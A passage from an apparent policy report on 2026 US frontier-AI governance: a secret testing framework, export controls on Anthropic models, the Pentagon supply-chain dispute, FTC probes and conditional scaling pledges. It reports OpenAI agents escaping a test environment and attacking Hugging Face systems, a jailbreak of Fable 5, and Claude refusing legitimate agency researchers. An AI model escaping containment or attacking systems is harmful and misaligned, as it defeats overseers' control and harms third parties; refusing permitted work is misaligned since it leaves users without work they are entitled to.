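Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Foreign governments also had reason to want the text, since Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners. In May, a source had already asked whether the government's window would stop companies from sharing a model with allies so that the allies could run their own safety tests.

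Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend, since developers could train on published tasks and aim just below a published threshold. These reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality, the choice of partners or the steps a company must follow, so officials could publish those and still keep the test secret.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, and there was no known release by early December. Administration officials met six leading AI companies on 3 December. CNA's report on the meeting described an agenda covering the Accord and a question about cryptography, and did not mention the framework. Officials may have been using the framework privately by then, but public evidence does not show whether they were.

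### Which companies take part, and which models officials have seen

The White House has not published a list of participants. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has published an account that names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. The same companies attended the August meetings, which is a much smaller commitment than handing over a model.

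On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. The framework did not exist yet, so officials were asking Meta to join an informal practice that the order did not yet fully define.

Officials had some involvement with at least four models before the framework was ready, according to Forlini:

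- Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from Anthropic. Officials worked with the company on their security after restricting them in June.
- GPT-5.6, from OpenAI. The government worked closely with the company before the launch on 9 July.
- 3.5 Flash Cyber, from Google. The company said on 21 July that it had made the model available to the government before release.

These cases show that access was already common, but not how the framework works. None of the reports confirms that the NSA designated any of the four a covered frontier model. There is also no public record of a model going through the finished process, so the public cannot tell whether the reviews are working well.

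### The dispute over voluntary review

Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote between the cancellation and the signing, when it seemed possible that no order would be signed. They considered the draft about as mild as a serious response to frontier models could be. Most of it directed the government to strengthen its own defences, and the rest extended CAISI's voluntary testing with more coordination. They argued that opponents who rejected even this were objecting to the government having any settled role.

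They also denied that cancelling the order would keep the government away from the models. Officials would still want access, they argued, and would get it through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had called this alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They added that businesses might hesitate to use new models that nobody had checked, and that after a serious attack the White House would have to write rules in a hurry, which could be much harsher.

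The draft's most concrete drawback is delay, because a developer that gave the government 90 days would release its model later than a rival that did not participate. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept this, and they also doubt whether CAISI could handle the work. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would be reviewing about six models at once if they had 90 days for each, and about two if they had 30. The signed order therefore reduces both the testers' workload and the delay. A developer could reduce the delay further by running its own final tests during those 30 days.

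Favouritism is harder to fix. Officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some companies, and those left out may be less prepared for an attack. Unequal treatment is hard to detect because the benchmark is secret and a developer can't compare its score with a competitor's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also warns that officials could widen or narrow the scope of the review without telling the public. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners, and the partners' names some months later, would reduce the risk of favouritism without revealing anything about the test.

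Sacks fears that a voluntary review will gradually become a licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray (2026) call the order voluntary in form but note that it builds significant machinery for reviewing models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Even without a new law, commercial pressure could have much the same effect on some companies. TechTarget doubts that participation will be voluntary in practice for those that want federal contracts.

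These objections apply more to a badly run review than to review itself. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought review was worth its drawbacks because of the cyber threat, though they accepted that reasonable people could disagree. Their case became stronger when the window was cut to 30 days. An informal system also has all three problems, since even without a written procedure officials can delay a model, favour a company or make a request that a company dare not refuse.

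The back channels continued after the signing. Officials restricted Anthropic's models only weeks later, which fits the prediction of improvised action, although the framework was not ready in time to prevent it. The White House also lost much of the benefit of a finished text by keeping it private. A company in the process may now know the terms, but outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them equally or still negotiate each case separately. This secrecy strengthens Frazier and Rozenshtein's conclusion that stability would have to come from Congress.

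### Planning a release around a secret threshold

Developers can plan for some of this. Skadden advises them to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. They can also ask early whether a model is covered, prepare a secure way to share it and draw up their own list of suitable partners. A company that measures its model's hacking ability can make a reasonable guess about whether the model is covered, especially if it is clearly stronger or weaker than Mythos.

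Models near the NSA's threshold are difficult to classify because developers cannot calculate in advance whether a model will cross it, as they could with the computing threshold in Biden's revoked order. Officials also have to maintain the benchmark and may change it as they do, so a model that would have been exempt in August could be covered in November.

The order sets no deadline for the NSA's answer either. A developer that wants to give its model to partners on 1 October might ask the government on 1 August, keep September free for the review, and still have no answer on 1 September. It can offer the government access anyway, postpone the launch, or launch on schedule and risk annoying officials who buy its products. All three are legal, and the order gives no guidance on which to choose. The private framework may set a deadline, in which case participants can plan much better than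 companies that have never seen it.

Other things are just as hard to predict from the public text:

- whether officials will accept the partners that the developer has already promised early access;
- whether the developer can share the model with a foreign government's testers during the 30 days;
- what officials will do if they dislike the results but have no power under section 3 to delay the release.

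Large developers will probably cope best, because a company learns a little about where the threshold lies from each answer the NSA gives it. A developer that submits five models a year can narrow the threshold down, while a smaller company that submits one learns much less and may not have been present when officials explained the framework.

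## The compulsory powers behind a voluntary request

EO 14409 disclaims any power to license models, and its section on frontier models gives officials no way to stop a release. However, older statutes let officials block a release or hurt a developer that refuses a request. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* pointed out that the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two newest models ten days after the president signed the order.

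| Power and statute | Trigger | Procedure | What officials can impose | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control: Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A risk that technology will reach a hostile military or intelligence service, or a new technology essential to national security | A private letter to the company, without a hearing | A licence requirement, with fines or prison for violations | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
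| Exclusion from military systems: 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system | Consultation, a written finding that nothing milder would work, and notice to Congress | Exclusion from contracts for those systems | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Exclusion from an agency's supply chain: 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | A risk that any person will sabotage or manipulate what the agency buys | Similar findings, plus notice to the company and a chance to respond | Exclusion as a contractor or subcontractor | Anthropic, March 2026 |
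| Compelled supply: Defense Production Act of 1950 | A need of national defence | A priority order to the company | A duty to accept the order and fill it first | Threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Consumer protection: Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | A misleading claim that matters to customers | An investigation, then a settlement or a formal case | An order on future conduct, with penalties for breaking it | Industry-wide probe, confirmed in September 2026 |

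Officials can make an informal request without relying on a statute or following a set procedure. Its weight depends on whether the company believes they would use one of these powers if it refused.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department usually publishes its rules, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to firms that sell semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China.

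Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public that week. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a smaller group with some safeguards lifted.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied wherever the person was, including in Anthropic's own US offices. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

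The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. Under the 2018 Act, Commerce can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

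Officials had heard about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the warning came from an Amazon researcher and reached the administration through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Another reason may have been a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a report mentioned by Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

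Anthropic complied but called the directive a misunderstanding. It had received only spoken evidence of the jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

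If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, restricting Fable 5 alone did little to keep this ability from attackers. But officials may have worried less about those particular flaws than about the safeguards. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so a better bypass could expose much more. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak and was relying on monitoring to catch it quickly.

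Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not free Fable 5.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models for everyone. He cited his export bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
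- **1 July:** Anthropic began restoring access, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the president had specified that his order should not be read as authorizing licensing, but Commerce had used a different law to do something very close to it.

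### Was the directive lawful?

Export rules have covered software and source code for decades, so Commerce can control some intangible items. But Mayer Brown calls the directive unprecedented and doubts several parts of its legal basis.

One doubt is whether a model counts as "technology" under the 2018 Act, which defines the word as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Commerce did not say what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary for. President Biden's export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, extended controls to model weights but not to models.

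Customers also never received the weights. They sent prompts over the internet and got answers back. Commerce's export bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

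The directive's scope is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the directive applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese officer. Commerce has a better argument on the facts, because Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some basis for finding a risk.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency actions, so a challenger generally has to show that the department went beyond its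 powers or violated the Constitution.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. The withdrawal probably gave Legion most of what it wanted from the court, and there is no reported ruling on whether the directive was lawful. A short restriction can therefore achieve its purpose and end before any court reviews it.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a limited release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government what the model could do. The announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, said OpenAI would start with a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and had told officials who they were.

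OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and said it was the best way to reach more users within weeks. OpenAI was also working with the administration on the framework under EO 14409 and on a repeatable process for later models. The general release followed on 9 July, thirteen days after the announcement.

OpenAI described a request, and nothing suggests that Commerce sent it a directive. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. A directive could have cut OpenAI off from all its GPT-5.6 customers for an unknown period, whereas agreeing to the request cut it off from most of them for less than two weeks. Even a small chance of a directive could make agreeing the less damaging choice.

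This does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. It had reportedly favoured voluntary vetting in May, before the directive, and a staged release has security benefits of its own. The request may have matched what the company was already willing to do.

Courts have given officials a lot of room to make requests of private companies. The main limit comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the gun-rights group accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it. The Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress speech. An AI developer would have trouble using this precedent against a request to delay a model, because it would have to show that the request contained a threat and that the conduct officials targeted, such as releasing the model, was protected speech. A company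 that has already agreed to a request also has little reason to sue.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

The government has the most freedom when it is buying. It can normally choose its suppliers, and nobody disputes that the Department of War could have replaced Anthropic. The dispute was over whether the department could also label the company a danger and drive away its other customers.

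American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

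In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI made it possible to learn so much from scattered data.

The department thought that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the president. He argues that commanders face uncertainty if a company keeps control over how they may lawfully use a tool they depend on. He thinks a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical systems owes the government more certainty than Anthropic offered.

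Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

The two threats contradict each other, as the judge in California later noted, because one treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treats it as essential. The second threat was also legally uncertain. The Act lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. But Commerce's rules allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were among those terms. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has considered it.

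Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both exclusion statutes in the table.

Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with questions about the measures. For most AI companies, such a threat would be more serious than losing an ordinary sale.

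### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Under the 2018 supply chain law, a company must file its challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic brought its other claims in a federal trial court in California.

The early results already differed. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. The main rulings then went in opposite directions:

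| | California trial court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Who must pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Need for hostile intent** | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| **Why Hegseth acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Skipped procedures** | Serious enough to make the designation unlawful | Harmless |
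| **Result** | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation stands |

Judge Lin found that § 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The government conceded that Anthropic's model was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The department tests each new version before deploying it, and Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model after that. The day after the designation, the official who had written the memo justifying it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make a public example of the company, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

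She ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor, rejecting its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and leaving the department free to end its contracts by lawful means. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic.

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic's training influences which requests Claude refuses, so the company could limit a military operation without any access to the deployed model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on an earlier case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. The majority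 found it reasonable for the department to fear that a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that this statute, like the other one, required malice.

The majority's concern has some force, since testers cannot try every situation a soldier might face. But it applies to any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests. The evidence about Anthropic in particular was also thin. Judge Lin found that the refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had worked to fix them. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he did not object to the operation in question.

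The two rulings are legally compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's decision from its own. But they directly conflict on why Hegseth acted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that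 had favoured the executive.

The surviving designation also affects other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement and to find out where they use Claude, even indirectly. Mondaq adds that contractors have no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create these risks.

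Anthropic's two limits on use were part of how it governed itself, and the department excluded the company for refusing to drop them. Other developers that want military customers now have a reason to write fewer such limits, or to keep quiet about them.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could instead penalise a company for breaking its promises, even those the law did not require it to make. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect what they choose.

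The FTC's investigators can demand documents and testimony. If they find a violation, the commission can settle with the company or bring a case to obtain an order on its future conduct. A first deception often brings no fine, but violating the order can bring a very large one. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

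Suppose a signatory of the Accord tells customers in January 2027 that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, when it has not hired one. The FTC would have a good case, because the statement is specific, false, and about something a bank or hospital might care about when choosing a model. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that promised "robust" controls and had mediocre ones, because reasonable people disagree about what "robust" means.

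The FTC would face other difficulties with White House pledges. Companies make these pledges to a president, so the commission would have to show that the pledges also influenced customers. A developer can also announce a change to its safety framework before acting on it, in which case it has not misled customers about the change.

This kind of enforcement rewards companies for being honest and for being cautious about what they promise. Investigators can check a developer's conduct against any precise commitments it publishes, a risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. Companies may therefore make vaguer promises, unless customers demand detail or a statute requires it.

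On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord was signed, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the probe had been under way for weeks, so the Accord did not prompt it. A probe is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and there is no public sign yet that the FTC will treat a safety pledge as an advertisement. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the same official helps coordinate AI policy and investigate the companies it affects.

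### What courts have settled

Very little of this law is final. Judge Lin's ruling is a trial court's and could still change on appeal, and the D.C. Circuit's could change on rehearing. For now, the position is roughly this:

- **Choosing a supplier:** an agency can stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes, as long as it follows procurement law and the Constitution.
- **Boycotts:** the secretary of war cannot forbid contractors to do any business with a developer. The government no longer defends this ban.
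- **Supply chain risk:** open disagreement over contract terms is not enough under § 3252. Under § 4713 the department can exclude a supplier without showing hostile intent.
- **Retaliation:** the courts disagree on whether Hegseth punished Anthropic for its speech.
- **Export control:** there is no reported ruling on whether an AI model is controlled technology, or whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export.
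- **Compelled supply:** no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act can make a developer drop its limits on use.
- **Safety pledges:** it is unclear when a pledge made at the White House becomes a claim to customers that the FTC can enforce.

### Do these powers support voluntary arrangements?

Compulsory powers might make voluntary arrangements credible. A developer that would ignore a request has reason to listen if officials can restrict its exports the same day. This is the shadow of hierarchy again, except that officials already have the powers and need no new law. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 fits this reading well. Within two weeks of the directive against Anthropic, OpenAI had accepted a short, limited release, and the government did not have to issue an order.

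The opposing view is that officials use these powers too unpredictably for a company to know how they will treat it if it participates. The main evidence is Anthropic's experience. The company had a testing agreement with the government, and in the weeks before Fable 5's launch it had worked with American and British officials who tried to break the model's safeguards. It still received the directive after a tip from another company.

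The rule for when a voluntary programme is worthwhile helps to separate the two readings if we replace the mandate with a directive or exclusion. Suppose either would cost a developer 100. If taking part in voluntary arrangements lowers the risk from 30% to 5%, the developer would spend up to 25 on it. If it lowers the risk only from 30% to 25%, because officials mostly react to tips, politics or quarrels over contracts, the developer would spend no more than 5. The threat is equally severe in both cases, but the developer has reason to spend heavily only if officials treat companies that cooperate noticeably better than those that don't.

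Federal agencies have not treated Anthropic consistently. While the Pentagon was excluding the company as a security risk, other agencies were discussing how to use its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Anthropic signed the Accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, but the government was still defending the exclusion seven weeks later, so cooperation with one agency evidently did not bind another. Just Security notes that some people suspected the administration had singled out Anthropic, though nobody has shown that the quarrel with the Pentagon caused the export directive.

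The cases of Anthropic and OpenAI are too few to estimate these risks, but they suggest that the powers do more to make a company agree to a specific request than to reward it for joining a standing scheme. OpenAI clearly benefited from agreeing in June, since it avoided a fight and launched two weeks later. Anthropic still faced a sudden shutdown after years of testing with the government.

One defence of ad hoc action is speed. Hoefer observes that policy on a new technology often starts this way because events move faster than rulemaking. Commerce ended the restriction in under three weeks, much faster than it could have written and repealed a rule. But other developers have to guess at the precedent each private decision sets, and Hoefer warns that these precedents can add up to a regulatory system nobody designed.

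Officials could make the powers more predictable without giving them up. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control based on the technical features that worry it, so that every developer knows where the threshold lies. Congress could go further and create a legal power to block unsafe releases, with clear rules for using it. Anthropic asked for this kind of process on the day it shut down its models. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private directives to one company at a time.

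## Company plans that need government to act

Anthropic's request for a legal way to block unsafe releases was consistent with its safety plan, which had relied on outside help since February 2026. The plan now includes safeguards that Anthropic recommends to every frontier developer but does not promise to adopt alone, because they lose much of their benefit if rivals don't adopt them too.

### What Anthropic promises alone

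Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI). In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised that, regardless of what other companies did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

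Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise with a conditional one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the edition of July, keeps the new structure. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
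|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, such as filters on dangerous answers | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model weights become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers | The same argument, made to hold against well-funded attackers |
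| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that models will not make a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automation of AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, and research much stronger security | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

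Anthropic expects to meet some of these recommendations anyway, including those on known weapons and sabotage. The separation matters most in the last row, where Anthropic says it cannot guarantee safety by itself.

Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and about once a year it will pay an outsider to check whether it followed its own procedures. It also keeps a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

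The new pledge to delay covers only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would then delay in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** It would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
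- **All its competitors have strong safeguards.** It would wait until its own were at least as good.

Suppose instead that Anthropic and a careless rival are both about to build such a model. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are safe, so neither promise applies. This may well be the usual situation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei has written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

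In April, Anthropic made explicit that it can still choose to pause in that case. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also explain what it did to encourage regulation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival's high-risk release, its Preparedness Framework requires it to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and says the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only after a rival releases a dangerous model.

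### Why the promises became conditional

Suppose a safeguard would delay a developer's next model by three months, and its closest rival is two months behind and ignores the danger. If the developer adopts the safeguard, the rival moves a month ahead. The public still faces a powerful model without the safeguard, and the more careful developer has less money and influence. Anthropic gives this reason for its new policy and adds that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

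The argument that company plans need government to act is weaker when a developer's own model is the main danger. If Anthropic prevents its model from sabotaging the company's systems, that risk falls whatever OpenAI does. The argument is stronger for a pause in training, because a rival can use the time to catch up.

A developer that accepts the argument may promise to slow down only if its rivals do too. It then needs to know whether they have slowed down, but companies keep their training runs secret. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the conditions Anthropic set for a credible pause. Several well-funded developers in different countries would have to stop on the same terms and check on one another. They would also need rules on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Governments are well placed to bring the companies together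 and inspect them.

How much a government has to do depends on what the developers want. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer assigns a value of 10 to both it and its rival slowing down, 8 to racing while the rival slows down, 4 to both racing, and 0 to slowing down alone. It will then slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will too, and a trusted inspector may be enough to persuade it.

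If racing while the rival slows down is worth 12, inspection will not help, because the developer would race even if it knew that the rival had slowed down. Only a penalty could change its mind. If the rival were certain to slow down, the penalty would have to be greater than 2. Anthropic's public statements describe a company that would slow down if it knew its rival had, but investors and competition could push it towards racing anyway.

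### Is the condition an excuse?

A critic quoted in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so in the original policy.

The timing supports the criticism. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold in AI research, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped the unconditional pledge two weeks later, just as the pledge was becoming more likely to matter. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones move ahead, had not yet arisen.

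The new promise is also harder to check. Outsiders could probably have seen whether Anthropic had paused, but they can't easily tell whether it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, which Anthropic judges for itself.

On the other hand, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little, and Anthropic now admits in advance when its promise would not apply. Later, in November 2026, it postponed training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which is some evidence of good faith. The condition therefore looks like more than an excuse, but it still lets the company avoid pausing in a close race, when a pause would hurt it most.

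### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The AI commentator Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

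That month, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that this incident was one of Amodei's two main reasons for publishing "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The other was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which was shortening the time between models. The essay proposed three steps:

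1. Independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in the United States and other democracies coordinate their pace.
3. Governments eventually seek international coordination that includes China.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. The first step needs only a company's consent, but the second and third need some help from governments.

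OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Later that month its policy chief, Chris Lehane, backed one federal proposal and said the company was open to another, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's own proposal, published earlier in the year, covered preemption in far more detail than measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models, which would leave policymakers to build much of what the proposal needed to work.

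In June, Anthropic had also proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small companies would be exempt even if they trained a large model.

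Amodei published the second part of his pacing essay on 30 November. Its five elements for legislation, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe them, are:

1. **Risk assessments** before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as public disclosure of serious incidents.
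2. **Testing** by government agencies or by organisations they license. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
3. **Embedded evaluators** with employee-like access.
4. **A waiting period** of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend it.
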